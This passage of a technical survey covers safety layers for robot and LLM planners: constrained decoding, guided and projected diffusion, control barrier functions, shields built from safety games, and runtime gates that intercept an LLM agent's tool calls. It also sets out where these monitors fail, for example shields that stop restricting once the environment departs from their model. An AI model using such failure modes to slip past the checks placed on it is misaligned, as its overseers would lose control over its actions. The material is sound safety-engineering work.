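| The plan is safe but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| The plan succeeds | 1 |

Within each range, a plan scores higher the closer it comes to the goal. The score penalizes a plan that breaks a safety rule less than one with an impossible action, so it discourages unsafe plans but does not prohibit them.

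Before training, none of the three models succeeded on any of the 200 test problems, mostly because they got the format or the actions wrong. Imitation raised their success rates to between 59% and 67%, and the verifier's scores raised them further, to between 70.5% and 76.0%. With only a prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 26.5% and 31.0% of the problems. All the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, which probably lowered the larger ones' scores.

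Recorded safety violations were rare after training, at 0.5% or less. But the verifier checks the safety rules only if every action in a plan is possible. Between 18% and 25% of the trained models' plans contained an impossible action, so nobody knows how many of those would also have broken a safety rule.

Comparing training sets gives better evidence that the models learned to follow the rules. Of the smallest model's plans that reached the goal, 80% broke a rule when it had imitated only plans for problems without rules, compared with 0.8% when it had imitated plans from problems where the rule changed the solution.

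Even so, a trained model can write a forbidden plan, and a low violation rate on test problems may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues therefore also run a verifier during use. If it rejects a plan, the model receives the reasons and generates another, for up to three attempts in total, and only an accepted plan reaches the robot. Every accepted plan is guaranteed to satisfy the encoded rules, however the model was trained, but training makes rejections less common. With the mid-sized model, the system produced an acceptable plan for 77.5% of problems after full training, compared with 0.5% without training, and needed half as many attempts on average.

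Designers can also keep the token mask on during training, as *GrammarRL* does. The model learns from its scores to do well under the constraint, and the mask still guarantees valid output.

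## Constraining generated trajectories and simulated traffic

Token masking works because a language model selects each token from a finite list, and the decoding program can remove prohibited tokens from that list. Many planners for robots and simulated vehicles instead produce paths made of continuous quantities such as position, speed and turning rate. The constraint layer has no list to filter in these systems, so it has to adjust the path itself.

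### From noise to a path

Diffusion models are a common planner of this kind. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, trained one to drive all the cars in a simulated street. They added random noise to recorded drives and taught a network to recover the originals. To produce a new path for a car, the program works backwards from noise:

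1. It fills the car's future accelerations and turning rates with random numbers.
2. A simple model of vehicle motion computes the path that these would produce.
3. The network reads this noisy path, the street map and the recent movements of nearby cars, and predicts a noise-free version.
4. The program moves the accelerations and turning rates part of the way towards the prediction and adds a little fresh noise.
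5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken 100 denoising steps.

The car carries out the first few actions, and the program generates a new path twice a second. The resulting motion resembles the recorded driving, but the network does not account for any rule the user wants to add.

### Guidance

Guidance adds the rule during denoising. The user writes the rule in STL, the logic of measured quantities, so each path has a score r that is positive if it complies. At each denoising step, the network proposes an average μ for the next version of the path, with a spread Σ around it. Guidance shifts the average before the program draws the next version:

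next version ~ N(μ + Σg, Σ), where g = ∇r(μ).

The gradient g gives how much the score would rise for a small change in each acceleration and turning rate. If the speed limit is 15 metres per second and the path peaks at 17, the score is −2 and the gradient points towards less acceleration before the peak. Zhong and colleagues also generate several guided paths and keep the one with the highest score.

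None of this guarantees compliance, because the program caps the size of each shift and then adds fresh noise, and the network's next prediction may pull the path back towards ordinary driving.

The table shows results on 100 scenes of 20 seconds each. Violations are in each rule's own units, so they are comparable only within a row. Realism deviation measures how far the simulated accelerations and jerks differ from recorded ones. A car fails if it collides or leaves the road. Without guidance, the realism deviation was 0.396 and 30.1% of cars failed.

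| Rule | Violation, unguided | Violation, guided | Realism deviation, guided | Cars that failed, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey a speed limit | 1.380 | 0.019 | 0.359 | 16.5% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.662 | 0.150 | 0.855 | 17.9% |
| Do not collide | 0.172 | 0.040 | 0.569 | 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 | 0.341 | 0.501 | 45.5% |
| Reach a given point | 7.052 | 1.943 | 0.564 | 38.7% |

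The speed limit made the traffic safer and slightly more realistic. Guidance to stay on the road hardly reduced road departures, while the share of cars that failed rose by half. The extra failures were probably collisions, which that rule's score doesn't include.

Most of the benefit came from gradient guidance. For the speed limit, selecting the best of several unguided paths reduced the violation only from 1.380 to 1.327, whereas guidance without selection reduced it to 0.039. Selection cannot help much if the model hardly ever produces a compliant path.

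### Control barrier functions

A barrier condition replaces the nudge with a requirement. Let x be the state of a system and b(x) a function that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available control satisfies

db/dt + α(b) ≥ 0,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe region, α(b) is large, so b may fall quickly. At the boundary, α(b) is zero, so b may not fall at all. A system that starts in a safe state and satisfies the inequality at every moment therefore remains safe.

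Take a car that is d metres from a stop line, travels at v metres per second and can brake at up to 4 m/s². Distance alone makes a poor barrier, because a car one metre from the line at high speed is still on the right side of it but can no longer stop. Subtracting the braking distance gives b = d − v²/8. If a is the car's acceleration, then

db/dt = −v − va/4.

With α(b) = b, the inequality becomes a ≤ 4(b/v − 1) for a moving car. At 10 metres from the line and 8 metres per second, b is 2 and the limit is −3 m/s². If the planner outputs −1, the layer replaces it with −3, the closest permitted value, but an output of −3.5 passes unchanged. When b reaches zero, the limit is −4, which the brakes can just achieve, so a permitted control always exists.

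### Correcting the path during denoising

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same inequality to denoising instead of driving. Time in db/dt becomes progress through the denoising steps, and the control becomes the change to each point on the path. At every step, an optimiser finds the smallest adjustment to the network's proposed change that makes every point satisfy the inequality. Many points of the initial noise lie inside walls. At such a point, b is negative, so α(b) is too, and the inequality forces b to rise until the point leaves the wall.

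In maze tests with a complex obstacle, a score of zero or more meant that the path complied. The unconstrained model scored −0.894, and guidance lowered the score slightly to −0.979. The basic version of SafeDiffuser fell short of zero by no more than a millionth, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to numerical error or to gaps between the sampled points. This version reduced the average task score from 1.016 to 0.770, while guidance reduced it to 0.502. It also increased the time for each denoising step from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds.

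SafeDiffuser resembles a broader family of projection methods, which replace a path with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. *DiRecT* (2026) describes most constrained diffusion planners as projection methods and finds that they differ mainly in when and how strongly they project. Projection enforces a constraint only if the optimiser finds a solution, and it can distort the path much as a token mask distorts a plan.

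One distortion is the local trap, where a point gets stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle while the rest of the path goes around the other way. This can happen because the basic version of SafeDiffuser prevents a point from re-entering an obstacle once it has left. To avoid this, Xiao and colleagues relax the condition early in denoising and tighten it towards the end. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) attributes the traps to correcting each point separately without accounting for how the robot moves. Its method produces smoother paths and fewer violations overall, but does not guarantee that each path satisfies the constraints.

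A path can also satisfy the rules and still be impossible to follow. In a path-following test in *Denoising as Projection* (2026), one guided method quickly improved its objective but violated the equations of motion throughout denoising, while a second method ended with almost no violation. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) add a controller that uses a model of the robot's motion to refine the path at each denoising step. They report better safety and success rates than earlier methods in four simulated robot-arm settings, one with fixed obstacles and three with moving ones. They also tried the method on a real arm.

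### Violations between sampled points

SafeDiffuser's guarantee covers only the points that make up the path. Suppose a path has one point every half second and a car follows it at 20 metres per second. The points are ten metres apart, so two neighbouring points can lie on either side of a parked car 4.5 metres long. Every point would then be in free space, even though the path goes through the parked car.

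The barrier condition has a similar weakness, because its guarantee requires the inequality to hold at every moment. In the stop-line example, the layer set the acceleration to −3 m/s² at a distance of ten metres. If it recomputed this value continuously, it would require harder braking as the car approached. If it held the value for two seconds, the car would reach the line at 2 metres per second and overshoot it by half a metre even under full braking. Recomputing once a second is enough in this example. After one second the car is 3.5 metres from the line at 5 metres per second, and the new limit of −3.7 m/s² leaves it room to stop.

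Xiao and colleagues leave the time between points to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. Another remedy is to add a safety margin around each obstacle. If the layer checks positions ten times per second, every moment is within a twentieth of a second of a check, so a car with a top speed of 20 metres per second is never more than one metre from a checked position. Enlarging every fixed obstacle by one metre therefore rules out violations between checks, but it also closes some gaps that the car could have passed through safely. Moving obstacles need a larger margin because they also move between checks.

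### Traffic that has to misbehave

Developers test self-driving cars in simulated traffic. If the other cars never cut in, turn illegally or cause a collision, the test cannot show how the car would respond. Learning from recordings does not solve this, because dangerous events are rare in them. *RiskFlow* (2026) notes that simulators trained this way aim to reproduce plausible traffic, not to provoke dangerous encounters. A test designer therefore has to treat three groups of rules differently:

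- **Rules on the system under test**, such as "stop at a red light". The simulator should record violations of these rules and never prevent them, because preventing them would hide the car's faults. If the car has its own constraint layer, the test should include that layer.
- **Rules of physical possibility**, such as limits on acceleration. These should bind every vehicle at all times. Zhong and colleagues rely on their motion model for this. When they removed it from their speed-limit test, the share of cars that failed rose from 16% to 61%.
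- **Rules on the other simulated agents**, such as "do not cut in". The designer decides which agents may break them, and when.

A collision in simulated traffic can count as a fault or a success, depending on the test. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) treats a low collision rate as good when it simulates ordinary traffic. One of its comparison methods selects paths to avoid collisions, but 7.3% of agents still collided and 6.1% left the road. In the paper's tests with a hostile driver, more collisions with the tested car and higher impact speeds count as better, but leaving the road still counts against the hostile driver.

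A collision is informative only if the tested car could have avoided it. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when another car cuts in ahead at a steady 10. If the tested car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by 6.25 metres before their speeds match. If the gap starts at five metres, even an instant reaction cannot prevent a crash, so the test cannot assess the car's judgement. With a gap of 15 metres and a reaction time of half a second, the car needs 11.25 metres, so a crash would reveal a fault. The cut-in breaks a traffic rule in both cases, so the designer needs a further rule that makes the other driver leave enough room for the tested car to avoid a crash.

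*CrashDiffuser* (2026) lets a user request a head-on, side or rear collision. It generates two seconds of movement, carries out the first second and then plans again. Each round takes about 15 seconds on an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip, so the simulation runs about 15 times slower than real time.

Most such generators rely on guidance, so the requested collision may not happen. Projection could in principle make the collision a hard constraint. *CCFM* (2026) calls it an open question whether this works in interactive traffic, because where the two cars would meet depends on what the tested car does next. For example, if the tested car brakes, a path that would have hit it no longer does.

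Simulated missions raise the same issue. If no player in Drinkall's war games could strike civilians, a researcher could not study how a nation responds when its opponent bombs a hospital.

### SafeDec: rules for a robot's next movement

Some robots choose from a short list of movements, such as "forward" or "turn left", so masking is possible again. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) constrains navigation models that choose actions much as a language model chooses tokens. Its rules concern positions, which an action's name does not specify, so it uses a simple motion model to predict where each action would take the robot. It then checks the resulting trace against an STL formula.

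Hard decoding sets an action's probability to zero if the predicted trace violates the formula. Weighted decoding uses the STL score r. If z is the raw number from which the model computes an action's probability, the layer changes it to

z + β × exp(αr),

where α and β are settings that control how strongly the score counts (this α has nothing to do with the α in the barrier condition). Suppose "forward" has z = 2 but would take the robot 0.2 metres into a forbidden region, while "turn" has z = 1 and keeps it 0.5 metres clear. The model alone chooses "forward" 73% of the time. With α = 1 and β = 2, that falls to 34%, so the robot may still enter the region. Kapoor and colleagues accept this risk because the motion model may be wrong, and an action that looks slightly unsafe may be the robot's best way out.

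The experiments tested three navigation models, SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer, in 200 runs per setting in simulated homes. One rule required the robot to avoid certain regions, another to avoid one region until it had visited a different one, and a third never to re-enter a region after leaving it. The experiments also tested a conventional filter, which replaced any action that broke a rule with a default such as turning on the spot. The table shows results averaged across the three models.

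| Method | Avoid regions: compliant | Successful | Visit in order: compliant | Successful | No return: compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.8% | 82.3% | 73.0% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| Filter | 100% | 75.3% | 100% | 68.8% | 100% | 69.7% |
| Hard decoding | 100% | 77.3% | 100% | 72.0% | 100% | 72.3% |
| Weighted decoding | 87.8% | 80.7% | 91.7% | 77.5% | 95.3% | 77.2% |

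Hard decoding succeeded more often than the filter in all nine combinations of model and rule, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. Each gap alone is small enough to be chance, but their consistent direction makes that less likely.

"Successful" here means that the robot completed its task, even if it broke the rule. *STeP* (2026), which also constrains robots with STL, separately counts runs that are both compliant and successful. Kapoor and colleagues do not report that figure, but their results limit what it can be. For the region-avoidance rule, at most 74.8% of the unconstrained runs can have been both, compared with 77.3% under hard decoding. By this measure, hard decoding did not reduce performance for the region-avoidance rule, but it may well have done so for the no-return rule.

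The perfect compliance depends on the simulator giving the robot's exact position and on a motion model that closely matches the simulator. Compliance dropped only slightly when the researchers added small random errors to each movement. They also applied hard decoding to a model already trained to avoid fragile and dangerous objects. Its safety cost, a measure of violations, fell from 0.205 to 0.015, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. The cost did not reach zero, presumably because the formulas or the motion model did not exactly match what the benchmark measures.

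Kapoor and colleagues consider only safety properties, while *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) also covers goals with deadlines. Its method changes a robot model's action probabilities as little as possible while reaching a chosen level of compliance.

### EvoPlan: symbolic plans and learned STL rules

A plan written in PDDL can require a robot to reach a shelf before picking up a box, but it does not usually say how close the route passes to a pedestrian. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, check the two levels separately:

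1. A language model proposes a PDDL plan. A checking program reports the first impossible action and its unmet precondition, and the language model repairs the plan.
2. A navigation program turns each action into a series of waypoints on the current map.
3. The layer checks the waypoints against an STL formula. If they violate it, the layer rejects that action and the system plans again from the last permitted one.
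4. During execution, a monitor applies the formula to the robot's measured movements and can also trigger a new plan.

The researchers use a search program to find the STL formula instead of writing it by hand. They start from recordings of acceptable behaviour and alter them to create bad examples, for instance by making the robot speed or crowd people. The program then looks for a formula that accepts the originals and rejects the altered versions. From recordings of people steering robots along sidewalks, it found 17 conditions, including "always stay at least 0.48 metres from the nearest obstacle".

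The learned formulas can also constrain an existing planner. For each candidate action, the layer predicts the next five steps. If the planner's choice would violate the formula while a person or vehicle is nearby, the layer replaces that choice with the candidate that has the highest STL score. In a driving benchmark, this reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and total infractions from 20 to 7. In 1,839 indoor navigation runs, the share that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one planner and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another. Success rates changed little. The layer doesn't guarantee that the chosen action satisfies the formula, because even the highest-scoring candidate may have a negative score, which means it violates the formula.

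The formula itself is a larger weakness. When Nukapotula and colleagues tested the sidewalk formula on 1,696 contacts with simulated people, it flagged only 51.8% of them. It also raised false alarms in 22% of the periods without contact and rejected 22% of the recordings from which the program had learned it. A proof that a route satisfies this formula is therefore weak evidence that the route is safe.

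In five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians, the full system completed every route but hit a pedestrian once, when it met a dense group and could not find a permitted new plan in time. With 50 pedestrians, there were about 2.5 collisions per run. Rejecting bad routes cannot prevent such collisions because it does not keep a permitted route available.

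## Looking ahead so that compliance stays possible

A shield uses its model of the environment to look ahead, so it can avoid dead ends like the one EvoPlan's robot met in a dense crowd. For Rule A, which requires that the battery never reach zero away from the dock, this calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The safe set for Rule A

A gate that checks only the next state would let a courier robot two steps from the dock with two units of battery take another step outward. The robot would then be three steps out with one unit left, too little to return.

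Let d be the distance to the dock and b the battery level. A state is safe if the robot can still comply from there, which for Rule A means b ≥ d. If b ≥ d, the robot can go straight back and arrive with b − d units. If b < d, the robot needs d steps but has power for only b of them. The shield permits an action if it leads to another safe state:

- A step outward leads to distance d + 1 and battery b − 1, so it requires b ≥ d + 2.
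- Waiting, or handing over a package, leaves the distance at d and the battery at b − 1, so it requires b ≥ d + 1.
- A step towards the dock leads to distance d − 1 and battery b − 1, so the shield permits it in every safe state.

The robot can recharge at the dock, so every safe state has at least one permitted action. In the earlier example, the robot leaves with ten units, hands over a package at the ward four steps away, and plans to wait there for two steps. After the handover it has five units. The shield permits one wait but blocks the second, and the robot reaches the dock just as its battery runs out.

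### Solving the safety game

Most rules and environments are too complicated for this. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the safe set by solving a safety game. One player, the system, chooses actions. The other, the environment, chooses what happens in response. The designer supplies an automaton for the rule and a simplified model that covers everything the environment might do. A position in the game combines the state of the automaton with the state of the model, and the system wins if no violation ever occurs. The computation works backwards from the violations:

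1. Let S be the set of all positions that do not violate the rule.
2. For each position in S, look for an action whose every possible outcome is also in S.
3. Remove the positions that have no such action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round removes nothing.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, write the test in step 2 as

CPre(S) = {x : some action u has f(x, u) ⊆ S},

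where f(x, u) is the set of positions that could follow x after action u. Each round replaces S with the part of S that lies in CPre(S). With finitely many positions the process must end, and it leaves the largest set in which the system can remain forever. The shield permits exactly those actions whose outcomes all lie in that set.

The table shows the computation for Rule A in a corridor four steps long.

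| Battery | 1 step out | 2 steps out | 3 steps out | 4 steps out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| 1 | safe | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 |
| 2 | safe | safe | removed in round 2 | removed in round 2 |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | removed in round 3 |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | safe |

With one unit of battery left, any action empties the battery, so only a robot one step from the dock reaches it in time. Round 1 therefore removes every other position in the one-unit row. Round 2 removes the positions from which every action leads to a removed position, and later rounds repeat this step. Round 4 removes nothing, leaving the positions with b ≥ d.

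Here each action has only one outcome, so the environment has no choices. The fire-alarm rule changes that, because the robot must stay put while an alarm sounds. Suppose an alarm lasts at most three steps and sounds at most once per trip. The backward computation then removes every position from which an alarm could leave the robot stranded. Until an alarm has sounded, the safe set is b ≥ d + 3. A delivery to the ward takes nine steps, so the robot must now leave with twelve units instead of nine. The hospital no longer has to rank the two rules, because the shield keeps them from conflicting.

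If an alarm could last for any length of time, the computation would remove every position away from the dock, and the robot would never leave. If it removed the starting position too, no shield could enforce the rules, and the designer would find this out before running the robot.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, under the model, later events could lead to a violation whatever the system did next. No sound shield that relies on the same model can block less. Their shield still blocks some compliant traces, such as a nine-unit delivery on a day without an alarm, because it cannot control when alarms sound.

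### Offering a list or correcting a choice

There are two ways to connect a shield to a planner. A preemptive shield gives the planner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, much as a token mask does for a language model. A post-posed shield checks the planner's choice and replaces it if necessary. When the courier is at the ward with five units, the preemptive shield would offer "wait" and "return". After one wait, it would offer only "return". The post-posed shield would let the planner propose a second wait, then replace it with "return".

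The post-posed design works with a planner that has no information about the shield, including one that has finished its training. But when the shield rejects an action, it has to choose the replacement. Any permitted action preserves compliance, although some may be useless for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues let the planner rank several actions, and the shield takes the first permitted one. Corsi and colleagues use the permitted control that is numerically closest to the proposed one. They note that this control may not be best in the long run and that choosing the best replacement is an open problem.

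### The first shielding experiments

In 2015, Bloem and others published an idea that Alshiekh and colleagues later adapted to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error and may therefore try dangerous actions early on.

One experiment used a 100-litre water tank. Up to one litre per second flows out, and one to two litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game had 602 positions. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100, which the rule excludes.

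In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, a rule much like Rule A. The shielded controller never broke this rule and scored about the same as it did without the shield. A simulated car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. Shielded robots in two small grid worlds also never broke their rules and tended to learn faster.

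The shields for the tank, the car and the grid worlds each took two seconds or less to compute. But these were small simulations, and the shields could read the exact state of the simulated world. The experiments showed that, given a suitable model, a shield could prevent violations during learning without making the controller perform worse.

### Probabilistic shields

A worst-case shield is of little use when a minor problem can keep recurring. Suppose that people in the corridor block each of the courier's moves with a probability of 0.1. In the worst case they block every move, so the shield would keep the courier at the dock permanently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed using probabilities instead. The model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action. The shield computes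 the risk that an action will lead to a violation, usually within a fixed number of steps, and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

Suppose the courier robot is two steps out with four units. The table shows each action's risk if the robot heads for the dock immediately afterwards.

| Action | Risk of running out before the dock |
|---|---|
| Step towards the dock | 0.4% |
| Wait | 2.8% |
| Step outward | 24.7% |

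After waiting, for example, the robot has three units and needs two successful moves. It fails if people block at least two of its three attempts, which has a probability of 0.1³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.028.

With a limit of 5%, the shield permits returning and waiting, but with a limit of 0.1% it would permit nothing. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses the safest available action in such cases. It also describes a relative limit, which permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available. With δ = 0.1, the courier may take up to ten times the lowest risk, so it may wait but not move outward. This always leaves at least one action, but it does not cap the risk. The shield permits the safest action even if that action has a 30% risk of violation.

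Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game *Pac-Man* and on simulated service robots, and reported that learning took orders of magnitude fewer attempts. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that can slip into lava. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agent still broke the rule a few times during training, while an unshielded agent kept breaking it throughout.

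These limits apply to each decision separately, but the risks accumulate. If every delivery carried an independent risk of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 deliveries would be about 63%. The calculation by Könighofer and colleagues assumes that the planner makes the safest choices later, but a real planner may take another permitted risk at its next decision.

### Computing the shield during the run

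An offline shield needs a risk value for every action in every state before the run starts. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier offline shield that took about six hours to compute on a laptop, even with a horizon of only ten steps. They propose online shielding, which calculates risks during the run and only for states the system could soon reach.

They tested it on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which the snakes choose a direction only at crossings. When the shielded snake enters a corridor, the shield starts computing the risk of each turn at the next crossing. The calculation covers every move the opponent might make, weighted by its probability, whereas a single simulated run would cover only one sequence of moves. A simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield, compared with 54 for an agent trained and run without one.

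Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and close to 30 steps took more than ten seconds on average. This is because computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps. The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the system must be able to wait for the result, and waiting uses up the courier's battery.

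A shield with a short horizon can also detect a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose the courier is eight steps from the dock with eight units of charge, its moves always succeed, and its shield looks five steps ahead. The shield permits the courier to wait, because the battery will not run out for eight steps. By the time the shield can detect the violation, no action can prevent it. For Rule A, the horizon has to be at least as long as the corridor.

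### A shield for a four-legged robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) shows in a simulation of a four-legged robot that shields also work with language models. A person or a planning model gives a command in ordinary language, and another language model translates it into a 17-bit string. The bits specify which feet touch the ground now and next, the gait, a speed from 0 to 15, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery and any disturbance. The shield reads both strings and changes the action if it would break a rule. Typical rules limit the speed to 3 on slippery ground and forbid galloping on steep slopes.

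The researchers could have computed a complete controller from the rules, but a model simple enough for that computation would have left out too much of the physics of walking. The shield enforces only the rules, while the language model or the person decides where to go and how fast.

One of the example rules, a liveness property, requires the robot to eventually switch to a walk after a disturbance. A shield can enforce this rule by making the switch itself, but it will then override some planners that would have switched later.

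The tests ran four robot designs through 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps (20 simulated seconds) per scenario. All the language models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Without the shield, there were 495 violations under human command and 560 with the planning model, or roughly one per thousand steps. When the planning model also received explanations of the shield's corrections, the total fell to 356. With the shield, there were no violations in any of the three settings.

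The zeros confirm that the program worked as designed, but the simulation did not test the design under unexpected conditions. For example, one assumption about the environment is that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, and the simulator kept to that limit. Rodríguez and Sánchez say that moving to a physical robot will require work on sensor noise, foot contact and the mismatch between real quantities and their coarse encoding.

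The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step because it mostly looks up entries in a precomputed table. The translating model reportedly averaged 3.6 milliseconds, much faster than a model of its size normally responds. The claim that the whole system fits into a 20-millisecond control cycle therefore needs independent confirmation.

A further test used odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are". The shield again prevented every violation, but the robot's average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. The shield changed only about 7% of the actions. If the averages use the same 0-to-15 scale as the commands, even cutting the speed from 15 to zero in all of those actions would lower the average by only about one. Most of the slowdown must then have come from later effects of the corrections or from something else.

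### Rules that change during the run

The shields described so far enforce a fixed set of rules. A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a rule. Corsi and colleagues divide the area that the robot can see into a grid, which has 400 cells at its coarsest. Any combination of cells could contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every case would mean computing 2⁴⁰⁰ of them. Computing a new shield from scratch at every step would be slow. Their dynamic shield divides the work:

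1. Before the run, a program computes one shield for each cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle.
2. During the run, the robot's sensors show which cells contain obstacles. The dynamic shield permits only actions that all the corresponding shields permit.
3. It removes positions with no remaining action, then positions from which the robot could be forced into these, and so on.

The third step is necessary because two rules can each permit an action even when no action satisfies both. The fire alarm went off when the courier was four steps out with four units. At that point, Rule A permitted only moving and the alarm rule permitted only waiting.

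The advance computation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. In 70 random navigation problems, updating the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing it from scratch. But the simulated robot acts every tenth of a second, so an update that takes seconds is too slow unless the robot can stop and wait.

The robot might also move into a position where an obstacle it had not yet seen leaves it no safe action. The shield therefore treats everything outside the visible area as an obstacle and permits only actions after which the robot can stay inside that area indefinitely. If the shield built from the next view permits no action, the robot keeps using the previous shield. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a safe action, but the proof assumes that obstacles do not move. A pedestrian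 could walk into space that the previous shield treats as free. Even with fixed obstacles, the robot sometimes got stuck in the simulations, where it stayed safe but did not finish its task.

### When the environment departs from the model

A shield with a wrong model can permit unsafe actions even if it reads the true battery level at every step. The faulty model in the earlier example assumes that waiting uses no power. When the robot is at the ward with five units, the shield permits a wait because the model predicts that five will remain. The battery gauge then reads four, which is still enough to return, and the shield permits another wait because the model predicts that four will remain. The gauge now reads three, but the dock is four steps away.

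In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, an event that the model excludes moves the game to a position that counts as won for the system. This makes sense for the proof, because the shield guarantees compliance only in environments that fit the model. But every action is permitted from a won position, so after such an event the shield stops restricting the planner. A designer should make the layer detect this case and switch to a fallback, such as stopping the robot and calling a porter. The courier also needs a fallback for states outside the safe set, where no action is permitted.

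Learning the model from data can reduce its errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents shields that account for the worst case among all models consistent with the data at a chosen level of confidence. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a system that keeps its current shield until a new one passes a test on separate data. These methods replace the assumption of a correct model with a statistical claim, but they still depend on the data representing the conditions in which the robot will work. For example, battery measurements from the summer may underestimate how fast the battery drains in a cold corridor.

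The shield also needs the current state as input. *Seaquest*'s oxygen level came directly from the simulator, but a robot has to rely on sensors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduces a method that accounts for noisy sensor readings and makes a controller safer by adjusting the probabilities of its actions. Despite the similar name, it does not block actions whose risk exceeds a limit.

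### Large models and cautious ones

A more detailed model makes the safety game larger. With 12 positions in the corridor and 40 battery levels, the courier's model has 480 states. The predicate "contaminated" doubles this to 960. Also tracking five people, each of whom can be at any of the 12 positions, raises the number to about 239 million. This growth is called state explosion, and it is the main reason shields usually rely on simplified models. For example, the simulated car's shield received only which side had a wall less than 60 pixels away.

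Simplifying the model makes a sound shield more cautious. Suppose the courier's model records the battery only in bands of five units. If the robot has nine units left, it falls in the band from five to nine, and the shield must treat the charge as five. When the robot is four steps from the dock, the shield will block another step outward, which requires six units, even though the robot has nine. A finer scale would permit the step but also add states to the model.

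### Planners that rely on the shield

A planner trained with a shield may never learn which actions are dangerous, because the shield blocks them before they can do harm. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with *Snake* agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some received a penalty whenever the shield blocked an action, so that they could learn from the shield's decisions. The table shows how many of 1,000 games the more aggressive agent won after each kind of training.

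| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| The same, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% limit and penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield, all four agents performed about equally well. Without it, the agent that had trained unshielded won the most games and had the fewest collisions. Penalties helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent may find it hard to learn why a blocked action is bad, because the collision it might cause is often several moves away. Explanations also helped the four-legged robot's planning model only partly, reducing repeated unsafe proposals by 59% in longer runs.

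A designer who trains a planner with a shield therefore has to keep the shield during use. Training without a shield does not guarantee safe behavior either. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) examined five navigation controllers that had no collisions in 100 random trials. A verification program, which checks a neural network for every possible input, found situations in which each controller would act unsafely.

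In the same study, running the shield all the time multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, although the shield changed fewer than 9% of the actions on average. The study reduces this time by proving in advance that the controller acts safely in certain regions of its input space and running the shield only outside those regions. This keeps the guarantee, but the proofs apply to one particular controller, so any retraining means repeating the verification.

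## Checking each action before it takes effect

A shield needs a model of its environment, and nobody has a complete model of an office full of documents, people and web services. A gate doesn't need a model if each rule depends only on the past, the present state and the proposed action. Most gates for agents that call tools work this way.

### One tool call, from proposal to verdict

Suppose a language model controls the courier robot by calling tools. The robot has just left the ward, and the model calls `enter(room_12)`. The gate handles the call in five steps:

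1. It intercepts the call before it reaches the robot's motors.
2. It translates the call into a typed event, which is a record with fixed fields. In the format used by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, these are the time, the actor, the kind of event (such as a tool call or a tool's result), the tool, its arguments and a set of labels. Here, a label identifies room 12 as the sterile room.
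3. It evaluates the rules. The automaton for Rule B is in the state "contaminated", and entering the sterile room would take it to "violated".
4. It reaches a verdict, in this case a refusal, and records the rule and the facts behind it.
5. It carries out the verdict. An allowed call would go on to the motors. This one goes no further, and the model receives the reason, so it can propose disinfecting first.

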